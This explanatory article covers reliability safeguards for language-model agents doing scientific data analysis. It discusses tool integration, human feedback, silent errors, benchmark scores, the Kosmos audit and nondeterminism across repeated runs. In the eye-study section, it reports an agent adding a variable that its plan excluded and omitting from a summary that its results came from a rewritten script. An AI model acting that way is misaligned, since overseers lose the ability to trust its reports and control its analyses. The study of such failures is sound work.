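# Tool integration and human feedback as safeguards in scientific data analysis by language-model agents

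## What data-analysing agents do and what makes a result reproducible

A data-analysing agent is a computer program that takes a dataset and a question in ordinary language, carries out a statistical analysis and reports a conclusion. It uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write text and code. Ordinary software runs the code and returns the output to the model. Scientists have tried such agents on social surveys, reef data and cancer mutations, and companies sell them for analysing business data. OpenAI launched one in September 2026 inside its ChatGPT Work product. Kerner (2026) noted in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark* that OpenAI published no score for it on any standard test, although its rival Databricks released a benchmark the same week.

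Language-model agents are attractive for data analysis because they are fast, but an analysis has many steps, and a mistake at any of them can leave a result that looks normal. In *Data-driven Discovery with Large Generative Models*, Majumder, Surana and colleagues (2024) argued that the models of the day could not make such work reliable by themselves. They asked for two safeguards, "fail-proof tool integration" and "active user moderation". Judging those safeguards requires knowing what an agent does with a dataset and what "reproducible" means when an agent produced the result.

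### From a question to a conclusion

One example uses the National Longitudinal Surveys, a US programme that interviews the same people over many years about work, money and health. The question is whether people's time preference, how much they favour present over future benefits, is related to their body mass index (BMI), weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres.

No column is named "time preference", so the agent has to start with the variable descriptions. The column DISSAVED records whether a respondent took more money out of savings than they put in, and SAMESAVE records whether they had no savings or the same savings as the year before. Majumder and colleagues report that their prototype chose both. Choosing these columns is already an analytic choice, a decision with two or more defensible options, since someone else might measure time preference by smoking or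 years of schooling.

The agent then cleans the data. Surveys commonly store a refusal or a "don't know" as a special number, which the agent has to find and remove. It may also have to reshape columns, for example by turning a category such as region into a set of columns holding zeros and ones. To let the link between saving and BMI differ between men and women, the agent adds an interaction term, the product of the two columns concerned.

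Then the agent chooses a test. It could compare the average BMI of people who drew down their savings with that of everyone else, or it could fit a regression, an equation that predicts BMI from saving behaviour, age and income. These answer slightly different questions, because the regression compares people of similar age and income. Either test yields an estimate and a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if no relationship existed. The agent must then report the result in words, with the right sign and units and without claiming a cause that the data cannot establish.

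### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop in which the model plans, acts, reads the result and decides what to do next. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a suite of more than 2,400 research problems for testing agents, describes a minimal version of this loop called ReAct, for reasoning and acting. The software sends the model a message history, which at first holds only general instructions and the task. The model replies with reasoning and a request for an action. The software performs the action, appends the result to the history and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model submits its answer by calling a special function, or after 100 steps, though most models averaged fewer than 12.

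Data-analysis agents usually run their actions in a computational notebook, a document made of code cells in which variables persist from one cell to the next. An agent can therefore load a survey in one step, drop rows in another and fit a regression in a third. Newer systems keep this pattern. *DA-Studio* (Liu, Zhang and Fan, 2026) presents one that goes from raw files to an exportable report by alternating between actions, code execution and feedback.

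The data stay in the notebook's memory, and the model gets only what the code prints. The minimal agent in AstaBench also cuts off each output at 16,384 bytes. A survey of several thousand people does not fit within that limit, so the model works from column names, summaries and a few sample rows. If no step prints the number of negative BMI values, the model cannot tell from the history that there are any.

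An action can be a tool call or generated code. In a tool call, the model names an existing function and fills in its arguments. For example, one plan in the 2024 paper includes a call to a function named `run_logistic_regression`, for which the model would have to supply the outcome and the predictors. The software then follows the procedure that the function's author wrote. With generated code, the model writes new analysis code for each task.

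Generated code and fixed tools can overlap. In another example from Majumder and colleagues, the prototype compared the wealth of people who had and had not spent time in jail, for 1985, 1990 and 1996. It wrote Python code that passed the two groups to a ready-made t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, from the SciPy library. The model still decided which rows went into each group, which wealth column to use and whether to include the setting `equal_var=False`. That setting selects Welch's version of the test, which does not assume that wealth varies equally within both groups, as SciPy's default does. A fixed tool's developer would make these choices once or require the model to state them as arguments.

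One advantage of generated code, as Bragg and colleagues point out, is that it can express a loop in a single step, whereas a model restricted to separate tool calls has to imitate the loop with a long series of calls. Generated code can also do things for which nobody has written a tool.

*VESTA* (Li, 2026) examines a system in which the model writes its own diagnostic tools and keeps them for reuse. The study covers three set-ups (no tools, fixed tools from experts, and tools written by the model) on tasks such as fitting distributions and time series. The version with model-written tools did better than earlier agent systems, especially on complex and specialised problems, but general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex fitted the simpler distributions better. These results concern how well the fitted models describe the data, not whether the model would build the same toolkit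 on a second attempt.

The form of the action also affects what a person can check. Bai, Huang and Li (2026), in *Demonstration of BobFlow*, observe that a chat window shows analysts little of the intermediate steps, while a notebook shows the steps along with all the low-level code details. Their system displays the analysis as a diagram of operations such as filtering and joining tables.

### Four kinds of repeatability

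Suppose the agent reports that people who draw down their savings have a higher BMI. Whether someone could reproduce this result depends on what counts as reproducing it.

*Computational reproducibility* means getting the same result from the same data and methods. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) uses the term this way for one of the tests in AstaBench, in which an agent has to regenerate a published study's results from its code and data. *Run-to-run consistency* is how closely repeated runs of the same agent agree when given the same data and prompt. A result can be reproducible even if the agent is inconsistent, because a saved script may keep giving identical numbers while the agent that wrote it analyses the data differently on its next run. *Robustness* is whether a conclusion holds under other defensible ways of analysing the same data, and *replication* means testing the finding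 again on newly collected data.

An invented example shows how little the first two guarantee. Five people kept their savings, and their BMIs are 22, 23, 24, 25 and 26, with a mean of 24. Five others drew their savings down. Four of them have BMIs of 26, 27, 28 and 29, and the fifth refused to be weighed, which the survey records as −1. An agent that never checks the variable descriptions averages all five numbers, gets 21.8 and reports that people who draw down their savings have a mean BMI 2.2 points lower than savers. Without the refusal, their mean is 27.5, which is 3.5 points higher than the savers' mean.

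Anyone who reruns the script gets 21.8 again. If the agent overlooks the refusal code every time, twenty fresh runs will all give the same answer. So the result has the wrong sign even though it is computationally reproducible and consistent from run to run.

A robustness check might catch the error. Comparing medians, for example, gives 27 against 24, because one absurd value hardly moves a median. But a regression of the same BMI column on saving and age would still include the −1. Replication might also fail to reveal the error if the new survey stores refusals the same way and the researchers reuse the script.

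Tracing a number to its source has the same limit. The Decoder's *Data2Story turns a CSV file into a verified interactive news article* describes an agent system from Oxford and Stanford researchers that links statements to the code or source behind them. Readers can check the origin of 93 percent of the visible statements, compared with 25 percent in human-written articles, partly because journalists rarely publish their analysis code. The researchers stress that a verifiable statement can still be incorrect, and the mean of 21.8 would also have a working link to its code.

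### The 2024 argument

In a position paper for machine-learning researchers, Majumder and colleagues called for systems that make discoveries from existing datasets, without new experiments. They divided the work into two tasks.

Hypothesis search means coming up with a claim worth testing. A user may supply a goal, or the system may search on its own for whatever seems novel or informative. Hypothesis verification covers every step from the claim to the verdict, including choosing the test, transforming the data, handling missing values, writing the code and interpreting the output. The authors called verification highly tractable and thought it "could be fail-proof", since a computer can do all of it with data already in hand.

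Language models looked promising for both tasks because their training on web-scale text gives them background knowledge for picking plausible hypotheses, and they can plan, call functions and write code. But the paper lists four weaknesses in models of the GPT-4 generation. They hallucinated, producing fluent statements with no basis in the data. They had little capacity for the slow, deliberate reasoning that long tasks require. They did poorly on rare cases, including specialised scientific software, and they were hard to steer with human feedback. The paper also warns that a system that tests very many hypotheses will accept some false ones by chance.

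"Fail-proof tools" were the answer to the unreliability of unconstrained code. In the prototype, the component that writes code can also call "structured, pre-defined functions with relevant arguments to make execution fail-proof". "Fail-proof" here refers only to execution. A tested function will probably run without crashing and compute what its author intended, but it can do so even when a column still contains −1 for refusals or a different test would have suited the question better. The examples of such functions include statistical tools matched to data types, but also a tool that runs whatever Python code the model writes, which does nothing to make the analysis in that code sound.

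User moderation is human input during an analysis that sets its direction, corrects it or decides whether to accept a result. Majumder and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to narrow the objective, correct errors and stop unproductive detours. They wanted the system to remember corrections for later questions and to ask for help at sensible moments. If models are hard to steer with feedback, as their own list of weaknesses suggests, user moderation has the same problem because it relies on feedback.

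The paper names reproducibility as the expected benefit but uses the term too loosely for its argument. To show why reproducibility matters, it cites a project that repeated 100 psychology studies and found significant results in only 36 percent of the repetitions. That is a failure to replicate findings with new data. The paper credits its prototype with automated experiments that others can reproduce, which is closer to computational reproducibility. Fixed tools could plausibly help a great deal with rerunning an analysis but do very little to make its finding hold in a new sample.

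### DataVoyager and its successors

The prototype, DataVoyager, divides the work among five roles. A planner interprets the user's question and breaks it into smaller tasks. A programmer transforms the data and either writes code or calls existing functions. A data expert interprets the output and draws conclusions, and a critic comments on the methods and how the others carried them out. A user proxy lets a person step in. GPT-4 powers the system, so the critic judges work from the same underlying model. The roles can exchange messages in any order, and the system can run with a user's question or with only a dataset and its description.

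The paper supports its position with worked examples from this prototype and citations to other research. The examples show that a GPT-4 system could pick sensible variables, draw up a plan and run a t-test, though in one of them a user had to bring the system back from a digression. They cannot show how often the system succeeded or failed. The authors also did not run the same tasks with and without fixed tools, or with and without a user, as a test of the two safeguards would require. They acknowledged that DataVoyager had no internal benchmark for measuring its progress.

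Ai2, where several of the authors worked, has since turned the prototype into a public service. Ai2 announced it in October 2025 in *Asta DataVoyager* and made it generally available that December, after pilots at more than 70 universities, institutes and companies. A user uploads a table, asks a question and gets an answer, charts, the code and a methods section stating the assumptions and statistical tests. Follow-up requests, such as controlling for baseline weight, add new cells to the same report.

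Ai2 also describes the output as "structured and largely consistent across runs". It gives no figure for this consistency, and the benefit it mentions next is less manual reformatting. The claim may therefore be more about the layout of reports than about whether two runs reach the same estimate.

The service retains parts of the 2024 proposal. The version that Bragg and colleagues describe has separate components for planning, programming and analysis, and can either call functions or write code. According to skills.sh's *Data Analysis*, which gives instructions to coding assistants that pass work to DataVoyager, the assistant should first turn a vague request into a precise question and wait for the user to approve it. DataVoyager can also pause a run to ask for input. The service is still available and free. According to Ai2's *Frequently asked questions*, users can ask follow-up questions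 for 24 hours and Ai2 deletes uploaded data after seven days, so anyone who wants to rerun the code later has to keep their own copy of the data.

Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026) describes a separate product for open-ended hypothesis search. The system starts from a dataset without a question, generates hypotheses, tests them with code and pursues those whose results most change the model's estimate of whether they are true. By the end of May 2026, researchers had used it to generate more than 46,000 hypotheses. The quality of the hypotheses depends heavily on the data. Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes a University of Washington class in which one group of students found that about half of the hypotheses generated from simulated reactor data were illogical and none were worth pursuing, while real reactor measurements produced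 about 15 possible leads.

Benchmark scores only partly measure how well such agents analyse data. When Bragg and colleagues tested agents on 239 problems drawn largely from published studies, the best score was 34 percent. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reported in April that newer models had raised the top score in this category only moderately, with GPT-5.5 ahead of the other new models. A language model grades the agent's hypothesis by comparing it with the published one, so a defensible analysis that reaches a different conclusion loses points.

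The same tests give some reason to doubt the value of dividing the work into roles. Asta DataVoyager did worse with GPT-5 than with earlier models, while the plain ReAct loop improved. Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for ReAct-style work, in which case elaborate workflows could lose value as models change. Comparing DataVoyager's code with that of human experts would be a more direct check of its analyses. When Ai2 launched the service, the Cancer AI Alliance, a group of four US cancer centres with its own version of the system, was planning such a comparison with expert biostatisticians.

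## How a finished analysis can be wrong without showing it

Checking an agent's code against an expert's is slow, but it is worth doing because an analysis can run to the end, print a plausible number and still be wrong.

### Why running code is weak evidence

Data analysis often lacks tests that define success, as Sara Altman and Simon Couch of Posit, a company that makes data-science software, point out in the description of a 2026 conference talk. A programmer who asks an agent to sort a list can write such tests, and the agent can revise its code until they pass. Nobody can write a test for the correct relationship between saving and BMI, because finding that relationship is the purpose of the analysis.

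An analysis can be wrong even though its code ran. A crash can reveal a misspelled column name or a missing file, but code that uses the wrong column still runs if that column exists and holds numbers. The result is a silent failure, in which the step appears to have succeeded and neither the agent nor the user learns of the error.

*ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 102 programming tasks from 44 published papers, and scores whether a program runs separately from whether it succeeds. *SciNav* (2026) reports that on these tasks, programs written by an agent using the older GPT-4o model ran 66.0 percent of the time and succeeded 16.1 percent of the time, so about three in four of the programs that ran failed the task. Some may have failed narrowly, since a program that trains a predictive model fails even if the model's accuracy is just under the required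 level.

Newer systems also fail silently. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly verifies its own plan, on 1,054 data tasks. The agent scored zero on 580 of them, and in 405 of those cases it returned a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a failure. Only 84 tasks ended with no result.

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) uses figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, so the right answers are known. In the weakest of four set-ups, 46 of the 71 programs that ran gave a wrong answer, and in the best, 18 of 87 did. In one set-up, the agents repaired 20 programs that had crashed. All 20 then ran, but only 14 gave exactly the right answer, and the other six no longer crashed to show that something was wrong.

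### Errors from the first column to the final report

An analysis can go wrong before any calculation, when the agent decides what the data mean. In the weakest Eurostat set-up, 39 of the 46 silent errors came from filters that selected the wrong part of a table. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives a clinical example in which an agent defines a group of patients by visit dates when the question concerns diagnosis dates. Both columns hold valid dates, so the code runs either way. Yuksekgonul and Zou, in *AI Agents for Data Science*, attribute many errors to missing context. An agent without information on how researchers collected and processed the data may make invalid assumptions, and models often guess what an ambiguous request means instead of asking.

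Bad cleaning can do as much damage as a wrong column. Suppose a survey holds 1,000 incomes (the numbers are invented). Of these, 980 are exactly 30,000, and the other 20 are 999,996, the survey's code for "no answer". If the agent removes the codes, the mean is 30,000. If it leaves them in, the mean is

(980 × 30,000 + 20 × 999,996) / 1,000 = 49,399.92,

or about 49,400. Nothing crashes, because 999,996 is a valid number. Unlike a BMI of −1, it is even a possible income, so a check for negative values would not find it. Two percent of the rows now supply 40 percent of the total.

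The same codes can create a difference between groups. If the respondents are split into two groups of 500, with 15 missing answers in one and 5 in the other, the group means are about 59,100 and 39,700, even though everyone who answered has the same income. Welch's t-test gives a p-value of about 0.02. An agent could therefore report a statistically significant income gap that comes entirely from people who did not answer.

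Combining tables carries similar risks. Yan and colleagues describe an agent that had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without specifying which rows belonged together and got a well-formed table of all 25 possible pairs. In another case the agent used an inner join, which keeps only rows with a match in both tables, and lost a whole year of data. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) lists further mistakes of this kind, in which the agent understands the task but writes a filter with the wrong boundary or removes duplicates by the wrong column. Such errors are common. Of the results that DS-STAR delivered, 17.6 percent used the wrong data or scope and 12.4 percent transformed the data wrongly, which together account for almost three quarters of its silent errors.

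Well-prepared data can still go into the wrong model. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, had an agent analyse how long patients' eyes took to reach good vision during treatment. The agent used a Cox model, which estimates how a factor changes the rate at which an event occurs. In the reference analysis, every five extra letters an eye could read on a chart at the start raised this rate by 43 percent, a hazard ratio of 1.434. The agent's plan for one run rightly left the number of injections out of the model, since an eye that takes longer to improve has time to receive more of them. The code included the number anyway, and the hazard ratio fell to 1.329.

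The agent then has to read the output correctly. In another run of the eye study, it reported that the drug aflibercept was significantly better for reaching good vision, although the reference analysis had found no drug effect. Wu and colleagues think it either invented the significance or read too much into the output. Posit's bluffbench tests for a related weakness by measuring how well models read charts that conflict with their expectations.

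The final report can overstate a result even when every number in it is right. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Kosmos* from an AI system that analysed brain tissue from mice. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0 percent of one class of membrane fats in cooled mice and 30.0 percent in mice kept warm. Untreated mice were in between, at 30.6 percent, and did not differ significantly from either group. The system's report described this "modest yet coherent shift" as a mechanism of adaptation to cold. An expert reviewer rejected that interpretation, partly because such a small change might have no effect on the membrane.

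### One clinical dataset, 27 runs

Wu and colleagues, at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital, studied which stages of a clinical analysis an agent handles reliably. They started from a published study of 7,802 eyes with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The original researchers had released their data and analysis script, which supplied reference values. Wu and colleagues ran the agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, between February and July 2026.

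The team used Claude in three modes. Chat is a conversation in which Claude does not run scripts on its own. Code writes and runs programs on the user's computer, and Cowork has the most freedom, including the choice of programming language. There were also three levels of prompt:

- Prompt A supplied the data and asked for two research questions.
- Prompt B named three outcomes, such as the time until an eye could read 70 letters. The agent had to write a statistical plan and carry it out.
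- Prompt C supplied a detailed plan, and the agent only had to carry it out.

The team ran each combination three times, for 27 runs. They assessed five stages: proposing questions, planning, selecting and preparing the data, running the statistics and reporting.

The agent did best at the early stages. Its 18 questions averaged 4.2 out of 5 for clinical importance but only 3.0 for novelty. Cowork alone proposed some less obvious topics, such as ethnic disparities, but the dataset lacked variables needed to study them. All nine plans under prompt B used a suitable family of methods.

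However, a good plan did not guarantee good code. The team rated two of the nine plans highest. One belonged to the run that added the injections against its own instructions, and the other led to a script that crashed. The least specific plan led to the most accurate selection of eyes.

In seven of the nine prompt B runs, the agent selected 5,794 eyes instead of the reference's 5,978 because it used a strict inequality, which excludes cases exactly on a limit. The median time to good vision was about 2.03 years with or without the missing 184 eyes, so the error was not visible in this headline figure. When the team questioned the model without giving it any data, it could recall the published figure of 5,978, but its reports still used the 5,794 from its own code.

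The detailed plan in prompt C mostly solved this problem. One run failed completely, and seven of the other eight had the right number of eyes. (According to the article's text, all eight did, but its table lists 5,809 eyes for one of them.) The injection count became a bigger problem. The plan excluded it and explained why, but the agent put it in the formula in every completed run. The hazard ratio fell to between 1.22 and 1.26 in four of these runs and stayed close to the reference value in the other four.

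One Cowork run also split the follow-up period into 83,088 rows, compared with 35,949 in the reference. This raised the concordance, which measures how well a model predicts the order of events, from 0.749 to 0.867. Since 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model would have looked unusually good to anyone who saw only the output. The same run reversed the direction of another hazard ratio, and Cowork confidently reported that eyes with better initial vision "paradoxically" kept good vision for a shorter time.

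The agent usually copied numbers correctly from its output into its summaries. But in one summary it did not mention that the results came from a second script, written after the first had crashed. In several others it gave the hazard ratio per letter, 1.075, although doctors normally use steps of five letters. This is equivalent to about 1.44 per five letters (1.075 to the fifth power), but a reader could easily mistake 1.075 for a much weaker effect. Of the 17 narrative reports, eight were fully satisfactory, seven had one minor issue and two had clinically meaningful errors.

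Wu and colleagues conclude that an expert must check the model formula, the limits for including patients and the concordance calculation before anyone reports a result. In their study, a researcher with six years' experience read the code of every run that deviated from the reference, and an author of the original analysis confirmed the findings. They argue that this "verification time-tax" offsets much of the time saved, but they do not measure it. Checking would probably take more work in ordinary research, where no reference values would show which runs needed a closer look.

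The reference analysis itself had faults. Later tests showed that several variables violated the Cox model's assumption that a factor's effect stays proportional over time, and the original script did not account for links between records from the same patient. None of the original runs tested the proportionality assumption. When the team asked for diagnostic checks, the agent carried them out in 17 of 18 runs, so it could do them but had not done them unprompted. The study covers one model and one dataset that people had already cleaned, so it hardly tests errors like the income codes.

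### How often agents are right

Benchmarks give a rough idea of accuracy, though they count different things. In 2024, the best agent in Chen and colleagues' main tests solved 32.4 percent of the ScienceAgentBench tasks in up to three attempts, or 34.3 percent with background knowledge from experts. The top score on the *ScienceAgentBench Leaderboard* is 33.3 percent, from OpenAI's o3 model of April 2025. Princeton University's *HAL* project, which runs the leaderboard, has paused adding new models, and the latest ones listed date from August 2025, so the score is a poor guide to current agents. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) also lists 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's authors have confirmed, so agents may have lost some points unfairly.

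The original BixBench contains questions about biological data that an agent can answer only by analysing the supplied files. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) reports that its own system answered 169 of the 205 questions correctly (82.4 percent), 7.3 percentage points ahead of the next system.

Whole studies are much harder. In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) gave agents the raw data, objective and methods of 20 published studies and asked for 138 result files. A program compared each file with the published one and passed it if it was close enough to preserve the main biological interpretation. The best of 13 models scored 48 percent in August 2026. On the newer leaderboard in Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon leads with 52.3 percent, and Claude Fable 5.1 is second with 51.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used in the eye study, has 15.3 percent,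 so Wu and colleagues' results may understate what the best current agents can do.

Some failures on BixBench3 are visible. Many low-scoring attempts stopped early or repeated the same failed step, and Claude Opus 5 lost points for badly formatted files. The length of the analysis also mattered. Across all models, 30 percent of results one step from the raw data passed, compared with 44 percent at two steps and 24 percent at three or more. Koch and colleagues suggest that early errors accumulate over long chains, which is plausible but does not explain why agents did better at two steps than at one.

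BixBench3 specifies the methods, so it does not test whether an agent can choose them. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* describes a test of that ability, using simulated genetic data with a known true answer. Each problem requires 3 to 13 interdependent statistical decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 48 percent on BixBench3, solved 28.7 percent of these problems, or 31.5 percent in its Pro mode. The gap is consistent with choosing an analysis being harder than following instructions, though the tests differ in other ways too.

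In DiscoveryBench, the source of AstaBench's data-analysis problems, an agent must propose a hypothesis that the data support. *SciDER* (2026) reports a score of 35.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, against 33.2 percent for Ai2's Asta v0 agent. Bragg and colleagues give the Asta score a margin of about 5 points either way, so SciDER's lead could be due to chance.

These percentages are DiscoveryBench scores, not the share of correct analyses. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026) explains that the score multiplies separate marks for the context, the variables and the relationship between them. An answer with full marks for context, 0.8 for variables and 0.5 for the relationship gets 0.4. The score does not measure whether the agent carried out the analysis correctly, so faulty code that happens to lead to the published conclusion can score well.

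Agents do better on some broader tests of scientific work. GPT-6 Astra completed 68.1 percent of the 70 tasks in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, which come from researchers' own workflows and are not all data analysis. On *FIRE-Bench* (2026), where agents try to rediscover published findings, the best agent scored 46.7 out of 100. Most errors on *FIRE-Bench* came from planning the research and forming conclusions.

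### The Kosmos audit

An audit of Kosmos, the system behind the report on mouse brains, also found conclusions to be the weak point. Kosmos, made by the company Edison Scientific, analyses data and searches the literature for up to 12 hours. Each statement in its reports cites either code or a publication. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to check them without seeing the code or papers behind them. The experts found 79.4 percent of the statements accurate:

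| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 82.1% |
| Synthesis or interpretation | 57.9% |

The percentages correspond to 47 of 55 statements on data analysis, 23 of 28 on literature and 11 of 19 on synthesis. The synthesis figure is uncertain because it rests on only 19 statements, and its 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 36 to 77 percent. Mitchener and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on synthesis to a tendency to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable.

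For data analysis, the experts tried to reproduce each claim with their own code, though the exact numbers did not have to match. They rejected one claim of a very strong correlation between two substances in the brains of the warm mice. The system had somehow mixed up the values for some animals, and the correlation was not significant with the right values. For synthesis, the experts had to assume that the underlying results were correct and judge only the reasoning. The 57.9 percent can therefore include reasonable conclusions drawn from a faulty analysis.

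Each discovery in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims. At the overall error rate, about five of them would be wrong, and Mitchener and colleagues know of no automatic method that reliably identifies which ones. They also warn that repeated runs may not lead to the same discoveries, and the audit did not compare repeated runs.

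## Why repeated runs on the same data give different answers

An agent given the same data and prompt twice may choose different columns, exclusions or tests the second time, and so reach a different estimate. Part of this variation comes from the randomness in how a language model picks its words, and part from small differences in the arithmetic of the computers that run it. How much either matters depends on how many analytic choices the instructions leave open. Changing the model version can also alter the result.

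### Random sampling of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, lower values favour the more likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token.

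Suppose an agent has to measure how trading in a fund changed over ten years, and when it chooses the unit, the model gives "dollar" a probability of 60 percent and "share" 40 percent (the numbers are invented). At a temperature of 1, about four runs in ten will count the shares traded and the rest will count dollars. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At 0.5 the two values become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 69 and 31 percent, and at zero every run counts dollars.

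A single sampled word can redirect the whole analysis, because the model reads its own earlier output at every later step. If the plan mentions dollar volume, the code and the report will probably use that measure too. Setting the temperature to zero would make the runs agree, but the user would not see that another measure was almost as probable.

### Differences that remain at temperature zero

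A model at temperature zero often gives different answers to the same prompt, though in theory it should give the same answer every time. Horace He explained why in September 2025, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the first sum rounds to 10²⁰. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model adds long lists of numbers for every token, and adding them in a different order can slightly change the token probabilities.

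Horace He argues that the common explanation for differing answers, that a graphics chip's many cores work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. Repeating the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gave exactly the same result each time, and the calculations that generate text normally include no step that depends on which core finishes first.

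The main cause is variation in how many requests a server processes together. The server batches several users' prompts to save time, and its arithmetic routines split sums differently for large and small batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control. The resulting differences in the sums are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one ranks higher.

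In one test, an open model, Qwen3-235B, was asked 1,000 times at temperature zero to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. It gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

All 1,000 answers were identical with routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size. These routines were slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some tuning. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same approach to SGLang, a program for running language models.

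*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics chips running a model can also change its answers. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the chain. Data-analysing agents also produce long histories, so they probably have the same problem.

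Scientists who run an open model on their own machines can make its arithmetic repeatable, but those who use a company's model over the internet depend on the company to do this. Even with repeatable arithmetic, the model is guaranteed to give the same answer only if its input is identical. A timestamp or temporary file name in the output of an agent's code could be enough to change the input to the agent's next step.

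### Open instructions and new model versions

Random draws and rounding matter only where the model has more than one plausible way to continue. Asking whether trading volume changed leaves the model many more choices than asking for the mean of a named column, because the question does not define volume or specify how to estimate the change. Although the instructions are the same in every run, they determine how much the results can differ, so more precise instructions can reduce variation without any change to the model's settings.

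A new model version changes the output probabilities themselves. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) used a fixed version of GPT-5.2, dated 11 December 2025, for an experiment on financial data in *AI "Errors"*. Fixing the version removes one source of change, but repeated runs can still differ, and it works only while the provider keeps the old version available.

### How much human analysts disagree

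Human researchers also reach different results from the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records on 2,053 football players and 3,147 referees, and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Each team reported an odds ratio, which is the odds of a red card for players with the darkest skin divided by the odds for players with the lightest, so 1 means no difference. The ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

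The teams used 21 different sets of control variables, such as a player's position or league. Neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained why their results differed. Nor did the ratings that other analysts gave their methods, so picking the best-rated analyses would not have produced agreement.

*Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger experiment in which 73 teams tested the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect (Gao and Xiao, *When AI Analysts Disagree*, 2026).

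Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one. The data included two measures of immigration and six of policy support, covering areas from pensions to housing, and immigration could affect support differently in each area. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they wanted to recreate a common situation in social science rather than find the best test. In that situation, researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. Both points can be right, because teams that started from the same question ended up answering different ones, which caused some of their disagreement.

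In the finance experiment that Huang and colleagues built on, 164 teams each tested six hypotheses, such as whether the market had become more efficient, on the same 720 million trades in a European stock-index future. The teams' estimates varied by about as much as the standard error of a typical estimate, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another. The organisers called this variation between teams "nonstandard errors". The work took about 27 person-years, which helps explain why such experiments are rare.

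### 480 attempts at one task

Language models make it much cheaper to repeat an analysis. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, tested how much the results vary on a task that a junior analyst might do. The data were 3,718 records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to

1. combine 12 yearly files,
2. mark people who had held the same post before,
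3. calculate the share of reappointments for each organisation and year,
4. fit a regression of that share on the number of appointments, and
5. draw a chart.

Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google attempted the task ten times at each of four temperatures with each of two prompt styles, for 480 attempts in total. GPT-5-mini accepts only its default temperature of 1, so all 80 of its attempts used that setting. The models had to write one script for the whole task under the single-step prompt and five scripts in sequence under the multi-step prompt. They did not receive their code's output and could not repair the code, so they were not agents in the full sense.

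The multi-step attempts finished less often than the single-step ones. Each script needed the file that the previous one had saved, so one failure stopped everything after it. Even if each script had a 95 percent chance of running, all five would run only 77 percent of the time. Gemini Flash 3 finished all of its single-step attempts but none of its multi-step ones, because its second script always contained a wrong file path. An agent that could read the error message would probably have corrected the path, so this result may not apply to agents.

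The runs diverged most from a human analyst's results at steps 2 and 3, where the models marked reappointments and calculated the shares. Scripts sorted the records differently, which affected the choice of each person's first appointment. They also differed in how they treated the 1.5 percent of records with no organisation. In pandas, the usual Python library for tables, grouping by organisation drops these rows by default, so two reasonable-looking scripts can pass different data to the regression.

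The regression slopes fell into clusters, as one would expect if the scripts followed a few distinct routes through the data preparation. They varied in size and even in sign, and some configurations gave different results even at temperature zero. The t-statistics led to more consistent conclusions. A t-statistic is the slope divided by its standard error, and analysts usually call a slope significant if its t-statistic is above about 2 or below about −2. Most of the t-statistics were close to zero, as in the human analysis. A few single-step runs produced values above 2 or below −2, but no multi-step runs did.

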